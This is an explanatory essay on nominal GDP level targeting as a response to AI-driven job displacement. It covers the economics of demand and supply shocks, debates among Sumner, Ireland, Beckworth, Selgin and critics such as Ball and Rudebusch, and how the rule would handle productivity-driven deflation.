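# Nominal GDP level targeting and AI job displacement: can steady spending growth prevent a political crisis?

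## The proposal and the ideas it rests on

Nominal GDP level targeting is a rule for central banks, such as the US Federal Reserve. Nominal GDP is the value of everything an economy produces in a period, at current prices, which is roughly total spending on new output. The central bank sets a path for nominal GDP, such as 5 percent growth a year, and later makes up for any shortfall or overshoot. The usual practice today is inflation targeting, which aims at a set rate of price increase, typically 2 percent a year, and does not make up for past misses. Some prominent economists who once favoured inflation targeting now endorse some form of nominal GDP targeting, according to Mercatus Center's *An Effective Monetary Policy with Nominal GDP Level Targeting*, but no central bank has switched.

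The rule's supporters offer it mainly as a remedy for ordinary recessions. It entered the discussion of AI because recessions and automation can both put people out of work, and some writers suspect that the public blames machines for what bad monetary policy has done. In its most ambitious form the argument is a chain of four claims:

1. A central bank can hold nominal GDP on a chosen path.
2. If nominal GDP stays on its path, automation will not cause mass unemployment.
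3. Without mass unemployment, there will be no political crisis over AI and jobs.
4. Without such a crisis, AI governance will survive, meaning the laws, public bodies, company commitments and international agreements that control how people build and use AI.

Each claim can fail while the others hold. A central bank might lose control of spending once interest rates are near zero. Spending might stay on its path while more of it goes to the owners of machines and less to workers. Voters might revolt over stagnant wages or a vanishing profession even when unemployment is low. AI governance might fail in a calm country because of lobbying or rivalry between states, or it might emerge stronger from a crisis because anger over jobs gave legislatures a reason to act. If each claim has an 80 percent chance of being true, assuming the ones before it are, the chance that all four are true is about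 41 percent.

The political claims have had much less attention than the economic ones. Transformer's *Would democracy survive an AGI-supercharged economy?* links explosive growth to high unemployment, at least in the short term, and to a widening gap between rich and poor. A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *AI could cause a drop in GDP even if markets are competitive*, comes nearest to the fourth claim. In its model, GDP falls while machines replace only part of human labour, then rises once they replace all of it. The forum's automatic summary of the post adds that even a temporary fall could destabilise institutions and threaten AI safety efforts, but the model is deliberately simple and the remark has no evidence from an actual crisis behind it. *The Politics of Jobless Prosperity*, an essay written before the November 2026 midterm elections, gives contrary evidence. No more than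 1 percent of respondents in a Fox poll named AI as the country's most important issue, and state bills on AI and labour were modest.

### Spending, prices and wages

A toy economy from Eliezer Yudkowsky's *The Robots, AI, and Unemployment Anti-FAQ* (2013) introduces the economics. Yudkowsky is an AI theorist best known for writing about the dangers of advanced AI. In his example, a hot dog takes 2 units of labour to make and a bun takes 1, so 30 units of labour produce 10 hot dogs in buns. Yudkowsky left out money, but we can add it by assuming that 30 workers earn $1 a day each and a hot dog in a bun sells for $3.

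Nominal GDP is then price times quantity, $3 × 10, or $30 a day. In a real economy, with millions of prices, growth in nominal GDP approximately equals inflation plus growth in real output. Five percent growth in spending can mean 2 percent inflation and 3 percent more output, or 5 percent inflation and no increase in output.

Suppose that people become worried and spend only $24. This is a demand shock, a change in total spending, which pushes output and prices in the same direction. If every price and wage fell by a fifth at once, nobody would lose a job. The hot dog would cost $2.40, a day's wage would be 80 cents, and all 30 people would go on working. But employers rarely cut money wages, and workers hate it when they do. Economists call this downward wage rigidity. If the wage stays at $1 and the price at $3, $24 buys only 8 hot dogs, which take 24 people to make, and the other 6 lose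 their jobs. The core of the case for the rule is that keeping spending at $30 would have prevented those job losses.

Automation, by contrast, is a supply shock, a change in what the economy can produce or at what cost, and it pushes output and prices in opposite directions. If a machine halves the labour needed to make a hot dog, a hot dog in a bun takes 2 units of labour instead of 3, and 30 people can make 15. If spending stays at $30, the price can drop to $2, every wage can stay at $1, and everybody keeps a job and eats 50% more.

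That result depends on the price. Suppose the machine's owner has no competitors and keeps charging $3. Then $30 still buys only 10 hot dogs, which 20 people can make, so 10 people are out of work and $10 a day goes to the owner. As long as the owner spends it, nominal GDP stays on its path, but the labour share, the fraction of national income that goes to workers, falls from all of it to two thirds. So the second claim in the chain can be false even when the first is true.

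For a long time the American figures gave little sign of this. An Econlib post (2016) put labour's share of national income at almost its 1965 level. It ruled out falling demand as a cause of job losses, because the central bank offsets it. If robots were taking jobs, the post argued, it was through wage inequality, which makes work less attractive to low-skilled people, especially men. A steady path for nominal GDP does not address wage inequality.

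In a footnote, Yudkowsky gives the usual reason a central bank can't simply target employment. The bank controls the quantity of money, so it can steer one variable measured in money: the price level, the exchange rate or total spending. Employment is not measured in money, so the bank affects it only indirectly, and only to the extent that a lack of spending keeps people out of work.

In practice it is hard to tell when that is so, and officials already disagree about AI. According to a Bloomberg report reproduced in MishTalk's *Fed’s Lisa Cook Warns Fed Might Not Be Able to Counter AI*, Federal Reserve governor Lisa Cook warned that unemployment might rise during a productivity boom without any slack in the economy. Ordinary monetary policy might then be unable to bring it down without more inflation. Axios' *How the Fed would respond to AI-pocalypse* (2025) sets out the case for cutting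 rates, with 2003 as the precedent. Output grew 4.3 percent that year, yet unemployment reached 6.3 percent in June, two years after a mild recession, and the Federal Reserve cut its interest rate target to 1 percent. The two positions are compatible. If productivity is rising and inflation is falling, there is room for more spending. If inflation is steady and people are still losing their jobs, the cause is something other than a shortage of money.

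### How the rule entered the discussion of AI

In a 2011 blog post, the economist David Beckworth asked which monetary policy would keep the economy stable if robots caused a surge in growth. Rapid productivity gains would push prices down. A central bank committed to stable prices would add money to stop that, and Beckworth feared that the extra money would feed an unsustainable boom in credit and assets. He preferred a rule from the economist George Selgin, under which nominal GDP grows in line with labour and capital, and prices fall as productivity rises. The post hardly mentioned unemployment. Beckworth's podcast returned to Selgin's book *Less Than Zero* in the Mercatus Center episode *Basil Halperin on Macroeconomic Policy in an Age of Transformative AI* (2026).

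Yudkowsky came to the subject through unemployment. By 2013 the American economy was growing again after the financial crisis of 2008, but many of the lost jobs had not returned, and news articles were blaming AI. He thought the timing did not fit that explanation. Over four centuries the share of the population working in farming had fallen from 95 percent to 2 percent, and the other 93 percent had found other work. Economists use the term "lump of labour fallacy" for the assumption that the amount of work is fixed, so that each automated job leaves one more person idle. Automation had also advanced at roughly the same pace in the 2000s as in the 1990s or the 1920s, so it could not easily explain a sudden change. The recession itself came from the financial system. Yudkowsky concluded that something must have gone wrong with what he called the engine of reemployment, which would keep new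 graduates out of work as well as people whom software had replaced.

Yudkowsky listed many possible causes of unemployment. Australia had kept nominal GDP growth much steadier than the United States and had seen no drop in employment. Germany had reformed its labour market, and its unemployment fell from 11 percent to 5 percent between 2006 and 2012, although it had twice as many robots per head as the United States. Licensing rules had spread. Some poor families lost 70 cents or more of each extra dollar they earned to taxes and withdrawn benefits. Yudkowsky did not claim to know which of these mattered most, and argued that it might not matter, since a cure need not address the original cause. Even if labour regulation had caused Europe's unemployment, he wrote, a nominal GDP level target might or might not fix most of it.

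He himself noted that American nominal GDP had already returned to its pre-recession level while the lost jobs had not, which appears to weaken the case for the monetary remedy. A supporter of the rule would answer that spending should be compared with its target path, not its old level. Spending that grows 5 percent a year is about 28 percent higher after five years, so an economy that has only regained its old peak is still far below that path. This is a good answer, but it does not show that closing the gap would have brought back every job.

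Yudkowsky also limited the scope of his argument, which later uses of it often fail to do. He was explaining the unemployment of 2013, and he made two separate guesses about the future. The first was that if AI became only somewhat better, it would probably not cause unavoidable mass unemployment, and he did not expect to see it do so within 15 years (by 2028). If it happened anyway, he would not call AI the problem while central banks had yet to adopt the rule. The second guess concerned very advanced AI. He expected a system capable of doing most human work to improve itself far beyond human intelligence before it had time to crowd people out of the labour market, and human survival would then matter far more than employment. He did not predict that stable spending would protect jobs from machines that can do everything.

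He went over the economics again in *A quick econ FAQ for AI/ML folks concerned about technological unemployment*, written for machine learning professionals on Arbital, a website for explaining technical subjects, and left as an unfinished draft in March 2017. The FAQ describes an up-and-coming view that people lose their jobs when too little money is flowing to pay their wages, and that monetary policy helps employment most by targeting the level of nominal GDP per head. The target is per head because a fixed total would leave less spending for each person as the population grows.

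Its best illustration is a babysitting club on Capitol Hill whose members paid each other in scrip. Parents wanted to keep more scrip in reserve than the club had issued, so each waited to earn some before going out, and the babysitting stopped although nobody had become worse at it. Printing more scrip fixes that kind of slump. Yudkowsky wrote that if great advances in automation left crowds of people idle, more money would be the first thing to try, but he did not think it would be enough. Much of the FAQ is about obstacles that money cannot remove, such as housing shortages, the cost of health care and monopolies that absorb any gain in income. The draft's promised section on nominal GDP level targeting is missing, so it gives only half the argument for its recommendation.

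### The replies

Tyler Cowen, an economist at George Mason University, responded to the 2013 piece by denying that the Industrial Revolution had gone well for workers. He argued that the machines arrived in the 1770s or 1780s, but British workers saw large wage gains only in the 1840s, after more than fifty years of trouble. He added that modern benefits, and regulations that raise the cost of hiring, make people more likely to leave the labour force. One commenter disputed the dates, arguing that steam-powered industry did not spread widely until the 1830s and 1840s, which would make the lag much shorter. Kevin Drum took Cowen's point further in *The Robot Revolution Will Not Be a Rerun of the Industrial Revolution* (Mother Jones, 2013). Drum argued that robots will automate cognitive work as well as manual work, and that in fifty years, when the wage gains should arrive, there will be hardly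 any work left for people to do.

The sharpest objection came from the essayist who writes as Gwern, in the comments under Yudkowsky's post. Gwern asked readers to picture an honest, willing young man with an IQ of 70, who cannot read past a third-grade level and should not go near moving machinery, and to count the job offers he would get on Main Street. Employers might not want him at any wage, because one careless worker can cost more than many careful ones earn. Gwern argued that machines had already replaced muscle and were starting to replace intelligence, the last thing people had to sell.

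Yudkowsky replied that the same young man would have found work in 1920, perhaps doing laundry, and that people still did laundry in 2013, so the change was probably in law, taxes or hiring practice. Gwern answered that most of the farm work that once suited such people had gone, and that comparative advantage did not guarantee a job. Comparative advantage is the principle that two people can both gain from trade even when one of them is better at everything. The principle is sound but sets no minimum for what the weaker party earns. Another commenter asked what happens if hiring the young man makes sense only at 50 cents an hour.

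Monetary policy cannot solve that problem. If nominal GDP doubles, his wage eventually rises to a dollar, but his rent and groceries double too. More spending can put people back to work when their labour is worth more than it costs to hire them and employers lack the money to pay them. It cannot raise the value of their labour relative to a machine's.

How many people are in that position depends on how many human skills machines can replace. The current version of the argument, in *Five misunderstandings about AI's labor impacts*, is that earlier technologies automated some human skills and people moved to work that used the others. AI together with robots might automate all of them, in which case employment could hold up through many rounds of automation and then drop steeply. The same post calls the argument that workers would have nowhere left to go "a little quick". But the possibility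 of such a drop means that centuries of successful reemployment, the strongest evidence in both of Yudkowsky's FAQs, are poor evidence about what happens when the last skills are automated.

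## How a nominal GDP level target works

The first step is to choose a growth rate for the path, usually by adding the inflation rate the central bank wants in the long run to the real output growth it expects. Beckworth (2024), in *The Fed's 2024–25 Framework Review*, adds 2 percent inflation to 2 percent real growth and gets 4 percent a year. The path also needs a starting point, ideally a time when the economy was neither in a slump nor overheating. If spending at that point is 100, the path reaches 104 after one year, 108.16 after two and 112.49 after three.

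Next the bank forecasts spending. A change in interest rates takes time to affect what people buy, so the bank can do little about the current quarter. Scott Sumner, an economist who has campaigned for the rule since the 2008 crisis, suggests in his Mercatus Center brief that the bank aim at spending one or two years ahead. If the forecast is below the path, the bank cuts its interest rate or buys bonds with newly created money. If the forecast is above the path, it does the opposite.

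In *The Robustness Properties of Nominal GDP Targeting* (2025), Peter Ireland of Boston College uses a rule to calculate the appropriate federal funds rate, the overnight rate that the Federal Reserve steers. The rule starts from the rate's long-run neutral level, which he takes to be 3 percent, and adds 1.5 times the gap between nominal GDP growth and 4 percent. Spending grew 4.6 percent in the year to the second quarter of 2025, 0.6 points too fast, so the rule gives a rate of 3.9 percent. Ireland concluded that the two quarter-point cuts of September and October 2025 were justified.

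Ireland's formula responds to the growth of spending, so it is not yet a level target. A level version would respond to the gap between spending and its target path. After a big shortfall, either version would call for an interest rate further below zero than a central bank can usefully set. If spending grew only 1 percent, for example, Ireland's formula would give a rate of minus 1.5 percent. The central bank would then have to rely on buying assets, and economists disagree about how much spending that produces.

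Ireland prefers to target nominal GDP by adjusting the quantity of money. In the Mercatus Center's *Targeting Nominal GDP Through Monetary Control*, he multiplies the stock of money by its trend velocity (how many times a year each dollar normally gets spent) to estimate the nominal GDP that the money could support. In American data from 1967 to 2023, when that estimate was 1 percent above actual nominal GDP, spending growth rose by about 0.6 percentage points one quarter later. That result is for broad money, which the Federal Reserve influences but does not control. For the monetary base, the currency and bank reserves that the Fed does control, the effect is about a quarter of a point, and he finds it only after splitting the data into separate periods. The base grew from less than $900 billion in 2007 to more than $4 trillion in 2014 with no noticeable acceleration in spending. Ireland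 claims that the Fed can control nominal GDP only on average over two or three years.

### Making up for a miss

Suppose a banking panic holds spending to 101 in year one. The target for year two is still 108.16, so spending must grow about 7.1 percent to return to the path. A central bank with a growth-rate target would aim for 4 percent again. Spending would then reach 105.04 and stay about 3 percent below the original path permanently.

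| | Start | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original path | 100 | 104 | 108.16 | 112.49 |
| Level target after the miss | 100 | 101 | 108.16 | 112.49 |
| Growth-rate target after the miss | 100 | 101 | 105.04 | 109.24 |

Much of the 7.1 percent growth would come from output recovering rather than from inflation. Suppose prices rose 1 percent in the bad year and output did not grow. If output then returns to its 2 percent trend path, it grows about 4 percent in year two, and prices rise about 2.9 percent. If the panic had permanently damaged the economy's capacity, more of the extra spending would raise prices instead of output.

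The central bank corrects overshoots in the same way. If spending reaches 107 in year one, it can grow only 1.1 percent in year two to return to the path. In Beckworth's example, an 8 percent boom is followed by a year of 0.15 percent growth, which could easily cause a recession. Sumner thinks the danger is small, because in an overheated economy like that of 2022, firms have more vacancies than they can fill and can slow down without laying people off. He also expects smaller overshoots if everybody knows that a correction will follow.

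McCallum had backed nominal GDP targeting since 1985, but in *Nominal GDP Targeting* (2011) he preferred a target for the growth rate rather than the level. In his example, spending grows 5.5 percent against a 4.5 percent target, so returning to the level path would take growth of about 3.5 percent the next year. He worried that this might be too tight. He also thought misses under a growth target would mostly cancel out, so spending would not drift far. That is reasonable if misses are random, but they often aren't. The Federal Reserve's inflation misses from 2012 to 2019 were mostly in the same direction.

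Supporters of the level target expect much of its benefit to come before spending starts to catch up. A firm deciding in the slump of year one whether to finish a factory that will open in year two would expect total spending of 105 at opening under a growth-rate target, but 108 under a level target. The higher figure makes the firm more likely to keep building, which adds to spending in year one. The same interest rate also provides more stimulus, because a 3 percent loan is more attractive to a firm that expects its revenue to grow 7 percent than to one that expects 4 percent. Beckworth adds that households would have less reason to hoard money in a slump or rush to spend it in a boom, and that the public would end up doing most of the adjusting.

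This depends on people believing the promise. In year two, the central bank has to tolerate 2.9 percent inflation in an economy that is already growing fast, and officials will be tempted to stop early. If firms expect them to, the support in year one disappears. A reader made a related point in the comments at Econlib (2017), noting that the Federal Reserve was supposed to be aiming at 2 percent inflation in 2008 and expectations did not rescue it. Another reader answered that traders had correctly judged that the Fed would not do enough. That is a fair answer, but it means that announcing a path achieves little unless the bank also convinces people it will buy as many assets as it takes.

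### Inflation targets and the 2020 scheme

A central bank with an ordinary inflation target lets past misses go, and it also has to react when supply changes. A bank with a nominal GDP target can ignore those changes. Beckworth illustrates this with a $25 trillion economy in which spending grows by $1 trillion, or 4 percent, every year. In a normal year, half of that growth goes into higher prices and half into more output. When supply is bad, inflation is 3 percent and real growth is 1 percent, and when supply is good, the figures are reversed. A bank with a nominal GDP target would do nothing in either case. A bank with a strict inflation target would have to hold spending growth to about 3 percent in the bad year and raise it to about 5 percent in the good one to keep inflation at 2 percent.

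In practice, central banks with inflation targets try to overlook temporary supply shocks, but they have to recognise a shock while it is happening. In 2021, American officials argued for months about whether inflation was transitory.

Lars Svensson, an economist who prefers average inflation targeting, objects that the rule treats prices and output as interchangeable. Spending can be on its path with 2 percent inflation and 2 percent growth, or with 6 percent inflation and output shrinking by 2 percent, and the bank would have no reason to act in either case. George Selgin replies in the Mercatus Center's *A Critique of Lars Svensson's Arguments Against NGDP Targeting* that a central bank cannot choose between these outcomes, because its policy moves prices and output in the same direction and supply conditions determine how much each changes. His reply holds when the fall in output is unavoidable,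 and he assumes this by having the supply shock reduce what the economy can produce by the same amount. If a temporary jump in costs pushes output below what the economy could still produce, the bank can trade higher inflation for lower unemployment, and the rule fixes that trade-off by weighting prices and output equally.

In 2020 the Federal Reserve adopted flexible average inflation targeting, which was meant to make up for some past misses of its inflation target. After inflation had been persistently below 2 percent, it would aim moderately above 2 percent for some time, but it did not promise to follow high inflation with low. It also said it would respond to shortfalls of employment, where it had previously responded to deviations in either direction. Ireland (2022), in *The Continuing Case for Nominal GDP Level Targeting*, complains that officials never said how much extra inflation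 they would allow. In September 2020 the Federal Reserve said it would keep rates at zero until inflation had reached 2 percent and employment its maximum, so high inflation alone was not enough to start raising them. It in effect abandoned the policy in early 2022 and formally dropped it in its 2025 review.

A price level target would have corrected for inflation both above and below target, but the policy it implied would have depended heavily on its starting date. Ireland drew a path for the price index that rose 2 percent a year from January 2012. Inflation had been low for most of the 2010s, so prices were still about 1 percent below the path in the spring of 2022, during the biggest surge in inflation in 40 years. Even by that lenient measure, he argued, interest rates should have started returning to normal much earlier. A nominal GDP path has the same weakness, because its starting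 date is also a matter of judgement.

### What the rule would have prescribed

Sumner argues that contracts set most debts and wages in money terms, and that people pay both out of money income, which nominal GDP measures and inflation does not. An unexpected fall in nominal GDP therefore causes defaults as well as layoffs, and can turn a recession into a banking crisis. Ireland puts more weight on the fact that officials can target nominal GDP, which combines the Federal Reserve's two concerns, prices and output, without a reliable estimate of how unemployment affects inflation. He thinks such estimates have repeatedly misled officials.

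Sumner's central example is the crisis of 2008–2009. In mid-2008 inflation rose sharply while nominal GDP growth slowed, so a central bank watching inflation had a reason to hold back when one watching spending had a reason to ease. A nominal GDP level target would also have committed the Federal Reserve to bring spending back to its earlier trend. Sumner argues that when it became clear in late 2008 that the Fed would not try to do this, expectations collapsed and made the recession much worse. Ireland's brief on monetary control puts more emphasis on the tool the central bank uses. The Fed cut its interest rate almost to zero in late 2008 and held it there until 2015, but still could not get inflation back to 2 percent. Ireland proposes targeting spending through money growth, which he believes also works when rates are at zero.

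The years that followed show how much the choice between a level target and a growth-rate target matters. Ireland's chapter for Levy (2025), in *Finishing the Job, Risks Ahead*, describes nominal GDP growth from 2011 to 2019 as slow, stable and in line with a 4 percent target. Policy in that decade was therefore about right by a growth-rate target, but too tight throughout by a level target whose path started before the crisis, because spending never returned to that path.

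Ireland and Sumner mostly agree with what the Federal Reserve did in 2020. In June of that year, Ireland proposed a 4 percent growth path for nominal GDP, starting from the last quarter of 2019. Spending was far below that path throughout 2020, so zero rates and large bond purchases were correct. Sumner credits the Fed's promise to make up for low inflation with much of the quick recovery, and says spending was back on its old trend by mid-2021. Congress was also sending out large relief payments, so it is hard to say how much the promise contributed.

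Nominal GDP level targets would have called for tighter policy than the Federal Reserve's in 2021. Spending had nearly returned to Ireland's path by the third quarter and was above it by the end of the year. Interest rates should have been back at neutral by the time spending reached the path. Beckworth's version, which uses forecasts, would probably have started tightening in the late spring or early summer. The Federal Reserve first raised its rate in March 2022. Sumner adds that under a credible level target, investors in late 2021 would have expected a correction, and long-term interest rates would have risen before the central bank acted.

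Ireland concedes that hindsight helps, but he published his path before the inflation, so this is better evidence than a rule fitted to the episode afterwards. It does not show how much inflation an earlier start would have prevented. Sumner accepts that supply problems caused part of the inflation, and the rule would have allowed that part.

### A futures market in nominal GDP

Sumner wants to take the forecasting away from officials. In a January 2019 Econlib post, he predicted that within 50 years the Federal Reserve would be willing to sell unlimited futures contracts on nominal GDP at a price implying 5 percent growth, and to buy them at a price implying 3 percent. These contracts are bets whose payoff depends on what nominal GDP turns out to be.

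If traders expect nominal GDP to grow 6 percent, they buy contracts from the Federal Reserve at 5 percent, and it loses money on every contract if they are right. To protect itself, it has to tighten, by selling bonds or paying banks more interest on their reserves, until traders stop expecting more than 5 percent. If traders expect 2 percent growth, they sell contracts to the Federal Reserve at 3 percent, and it has to ease. The Federal Reserve no longer needs an interest rate target or a forecast of its own, because it can tell from its potential losses whether to tighten or ease.

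Inside the band, from 3 to 5 percent, nobody gains by trading with the central bank, so the bank gets no signal. Under a level target, the bank would also have to move the band after each miss, to around 7 percent for year two in the example above. Ireland notes that the scheme would work with interest rates at zero but would require major changes in how the Federal Reserve operates in financial markets. The market would also have to be created, with enough traders to make its prices informative.

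There is some evidence that markets can forecast better than officials. Sumner's 2017 post praises an imaginary dialogue by Yudkowsky in which a central banker trusts experts who forecast 2 percent inflation, although bond prices imply less. Inflation did stay low afterward. But one reader pointed out that in 2008 banks left even risk-free profits uncollected because they lacked the cash to trade. Prices from a nominal GDP market might be least reliable in a financial crisis, when the central bank would need them most.

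### Late data and slow effects

Official figures for nominal GDP come out once a quarter, about three months late, and statisticians keep revising them. Revisions are a particular problem for a level target, because it depends on an accurate measure of the level. If year one's spending is revised from 101 to 102, the growth needed in year two falls from 7.1 percent to 6.0 percent, and by then the central bank may have eased too much.

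Sumner recommends averaging nominal GDP with gross domestic income, which measures the same total from the earnings side, and using models that estimate the current quarter from monthly data. A three-month delay in the data matters less if the central bank is aiming one or two years ahead. McCallum suggested a monthly substitute, a price index multiplied by industrial production. Ireland considers quarterly data an advantage, citing the half-point rate cut of September 2024, when officials reacted to monthly signs of a weakening labour market and the weakness never materialised.

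These replies reduce the problem but don't remove it. The main alternative, the Taylor rule, also has a measurement problem. It is a standard formula that sets the interest rate from inflation and the output gap, the difference between actual output and its normal level. Nobody can observe the output gap directly. Rudebusch (2002), in *Assessing Nominal Income Rules for Monetary Policy with Model and Data Uncertainty*, found that estimates of the gap made at the time typically differ from later estimates by 1 to 2 percentage points, while estimates of its change over a year are much closer.

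The criticism about timing is more serious. In *Efficient Rules for Monetary Policy*, Ball (1999) concluded that nominal income targets make both inflation and output highly volatile. Integral (2012) explains the model in *The Integral Reviews*, a pseudonymous guest post on a blog that favours nominal income targets. In the model, a change in the interest rate affects output after one year and inflation only after two, and this year's inflation equals last year's inflation plus a fraction of last year's output gap.

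Suppose the fraction is one half, inflation starts 1 point too high, output starts at its normal level, and the central bank keeps nominal GDP growing at its normal rate every year. Next year's inflation is already fixed at 1 point too high, so output has to fall 1 percent below normal. The year after that, inflation is still half a point too high, and output has to fall to 1.5 percent below normal. Then inflation drops below its target, and output has to grow unusually fast to compensate, which eventually takes it into a boom. The bank hits its target every year, but output keeps swinging from about 1.5 percent below normal to about 1.5 percent above it. A level target makes the first slump deeper, at 2 percent, because the bank also has to undo the initial overshoot. If new shocks keep arriving, the swings have no limit. For this reason, Ball called such targets "disastrous" in the 1997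 draft of *Efficient Rules for Monetary Policy*, where he found that they give inflation and output infinite variances.

The result depends on how people form expectations. In Ball's model, inflation carries on from last year, whatever the central bank has announced. McCallum tried several other assumptions in *The Alleged Instability of Nominal Income Targeting* (1997), and the instability went away. Richard Dennis reached a similar conclusion for both level and growth-rate targets in *Instability under nominal GDP targeting* (2001). He also found that the economy in Ball's own model is stable if the central bank aims only roughly at its target.

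Rudebusch estimated from U.S. data for 1968 to 1996 that expected future inflation has a weight of about 0.3 in determining current inflation, where Ball had assumed 0 and McCallum 1. He thought anything from 0 to 0.6 was plausible. He then simulated the Taylor rule and two rules that respond to nominal GDP growth, each with its best settings. He scored them by how much inflation, output and interest rates fluctuated, with lower scores for smaller fluctuations.

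| Weight on expected inflation | Taylor rule | Rule using yearly spending growth | Rule using quarterly spending growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.76 | 14.34 | 16.67 |
| 0.3 | 7.54 | 14.35 | 18.04 |
| 0.6 | 4.86 | 6.65 | 5.44 |

The model remains stable here, even under Ball's assumption, but the nominal GDP rules perform clearly worse than the Taylor rule. At a weight of 0.3, the Taylor rule still performed better when Rudebusch gave it output gap estimates worse than any he thought likely.

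His test leaves out much of what Sumner and Beckworth propose. The two rules respond to recent growth in spending, with no target path, forecast or promise to catch up. His score counts fluctuations in inflation as harmful whatever their cause. Integral also reviews a 2002 paper by the economist Henrik Jensen, whose model lets interest rates affect output and inflation at the same time. A nominal income target beat inflation targeting in nine versions of that model, and by a wide margin where supply shocks dominated.

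The length of the lags therefore matters a great deal. Spending responds to monetary policy sooner than prices do, and Ireland likes nominal GDP partly because this makes it easier to control. In Ball's and Rudebusch's models, the same delay in prices causes the trouble. Recent experience counts somewhat against these older models. Ireland points out that inflation fell after 2022 without the large rise in unemployment that the usual relationship implied, although recovering supply probably helped.

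Correcting misses gradually is a sensible precaution. In the example, the bank could return to the path over three years with growth of 5 percent a year, instead of in one year with growth of 7.1 percent. That lowers the risk of overshooting, but it also gives the firm with the half-built factory less reason to keep building.

### When trend growth changes

The 4 percent path is based on real growth of about 2 percent a year. McCallum's 2011 example assumed 3 percent. If trend growth rises from 2 percent to 3 percent and the path doesn't change, inflation averages about 1 percent, and after ten years prices are about a tenth lower than planned. If trend growth falls to 1 percent, inflation averages about 3 percent. Beckworth's argument that the rule also delivers 2 percent inflation over the medium run holds if supply shocks are temporary and evenly distributed, which is not true of a lasting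 change in productivity.

Selgin sees an advantage in a fixed path because the central bank does not have to predict how much the economy will be able to produce. It keeps spending steady and lets prices adjust to whatever output turns out to be. A central bank could instead let the path move. *A New Measure of the Stance of Eurozone Monetary Policy* (Horan and Sarnor, 2024) estimates a neutral level of nominal GDP from a rolling average of forecasts, and a central bank could target something similar. Such a path would rise as forecasters noticed faster growth, but it would also fall as they became more pessimistic in a long slump, which would remove part of the promised catch-up.

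The choice between a fixed path and an adjustable one would make a large difference if AI sped up growth. If real growth were 6 percent a year, prices would fall by about 2 percent a year under a fixed 4 percent path. Under a path adjusted to keep inflation at 2 percent, total spending would grow by about 8 percent a year.

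## Why the rule lets prices fall when productivity rises

If output per worker grows 6 percent a year, pay has to buy about 6 percent more each year to keep the labour share constant. Either money wages grow faster than before, or they grow at their old pace and prices fall. The table compares a fixed path of 4 percent annual spending growth with a 2 percent inflation target. It assumes that the number of workers and the labour share stay constant, so the average money wage grows as fast as total spending.

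| Yearly change, percent | Spending | Output | Prices | Average money wage | What the wage buys |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary growth, either policy | 4 | 2 | 2 | 4 | 2 |
| Fast growth, 4 percent path | 4 | 6 | −2 | 4 | 6 |
| Fast growth, 2 percent inflation target | 8 | 6 | 2 | 8 | 6 |

Workers do equally well in the last two rows, so falling prices don't make the average worker richer than an inflation target would. The case for the rule has to be that letting prices fall 2 percent a year does less damage than pushing up spending and wages by an extra 4 points a year to meet the target.

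### Falling prices with and without a slump

Selgin made that case in *Less Than Zero* (1997), when many economists regarded zero inflation as the ideal. He wanted the price level to follow the cost of producing things, an approach he called a productivity norm. Better methods would lower prices permanently, and a war or a failed harvest would raise them. The central bank would still add money when people began to hoard it, so changes in spending habits would not move prices. By one estimate, American output per unit of labour and capital grew about 2 percent a year from 1948 to 1976. Selgin calculated that under his norm, consumer prices in 1976 would have been about half their level just after the Second World War, whereas they had actually nearly tripled.

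Most people associate falling prices with the 1930s, when spending collapsed. In a slump like that, the first bakery to cut its price earns less on every loaf, and its cut alone barely raises the purchasing power of its customers' money. So each shop waits for the others to cut, and meanwhile they all lay people off. If the bakery instead buys an oven that halves the labour in a loaf, like the machine in the hot dog economy, it can cut its price and still make a profit. Bread gets cheaper in both cases, but total money income shrinks only when spending has collapsed, so a central bank can tell them apart more easily by watching spending than by watching prices.

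Selgin's main historical example is Britain's "Great Depression" of 1873 to 1896, when wholesale prices fell by about a third and real incomes rose. It shows that an economy can grow for two decades while prices fall, though Britain's grew far more slowly than 6 percent a year. Falling prices also hurt people who owed money. American farmers' crops sold for less while their mortgages stayed the same, and farmers became a large part of the movement for looser money in the 1890s.

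Selgin explains that propping prices up does damage because new money does not reach every market at once. The central bank buys bonds, banks receive the money and lend it at lower interest rates, and borrowers spend it on labour, equipment and durable goods before anyone else notices a change. Some of the projects they start make sense only while rates are temporarily low. He compares a stable-price policy to turning the volume knob during a symphony until the finale is as soft as the slow movement, even though the composer meant the loudness to vary.

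A 4 percent path is a mild version of Selgin's idea. His own norm would have total spending grow only as fast as the supply of labour, or of labour and capital together. Sumner applied this to the United States in TheMoneyIllusion's *Some thoughts on Selgin's productivity norm*. If output grows 3 percent a year and the workforce 1 percent, the labour version keeps money wages flat while prices fall 2 percent a year. If output grew 6 percent, prices would fall about 5 percent.

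### Beckworth's version for advanced AI

Beckworth recalled in the Hoover Institution's *Monetary Policy and Central Bank Targets* that when he was a student at the University of Georgia, Selgin introduced him to nominal GDP targeting as a way to handle surges in productivity. He applied the idea to AI in his newsletter, *Macroeconomic Policy Nexus*, in September 2025. The blogger elsiejang1 gives the figures in *A free market solution to AI benefit sharing*. Beckworth's scenario combined the fast growth and 4 percent path in the table's second row. He warned, as he had in 2011, that propping prices up with new money could feed asset bubbles.

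Beckworth also told the blogger that falling prices are a simpler way to share the gains from AI than taxing them and handing out the money, because cheaper goods reach everybody. The table shows no such advantage for people with jobs, since an inflation target gives them the same gain through wages. His argument is stronger for people whose incomes are fixed in money. A pension of $2,000 a month buys about 22 percent more after ten years of prices falling 2 percent a year, and about 18 percent less after ten years of prices rising 2 percent a year. But falling prices hurt anyone who borrowed at a fixed rate before the fall became predictable.

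Falling prices also leave less room to cut interest rates before they reach zero. Selgin replies in *Gentle Nudge Toward Gentle Deflation* (Cato Unbound, 2009) that the neutral nominal rate would not go negative under his productivity norm, because the real rate is almost never below productivity growth.

With a fixed path for nominal GDP, the Federal Reserve would not need to forecast when AI will raise productivity, which its officials disagreed about in 2026. Axios' *Fed officials warn AI's economic costs may arrive faster than benefits* (2026) reports that some officials saw clearer evidence that AI investment was raising demand for labour and equipment than that productivity was rising widely. Kevin Warsh, who leads the Fed, had argued that the technology's benefits for supply justified low interest rates. Alberto Musalem, president of the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis, thought it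 risky to count on future productivity to cure present inflation. Under a nominal GDP target, the Fed would tighten if the investment boom pushed spending above its path, and let prices fall if productivity rose later.

### One productive firm and ninety-nine others

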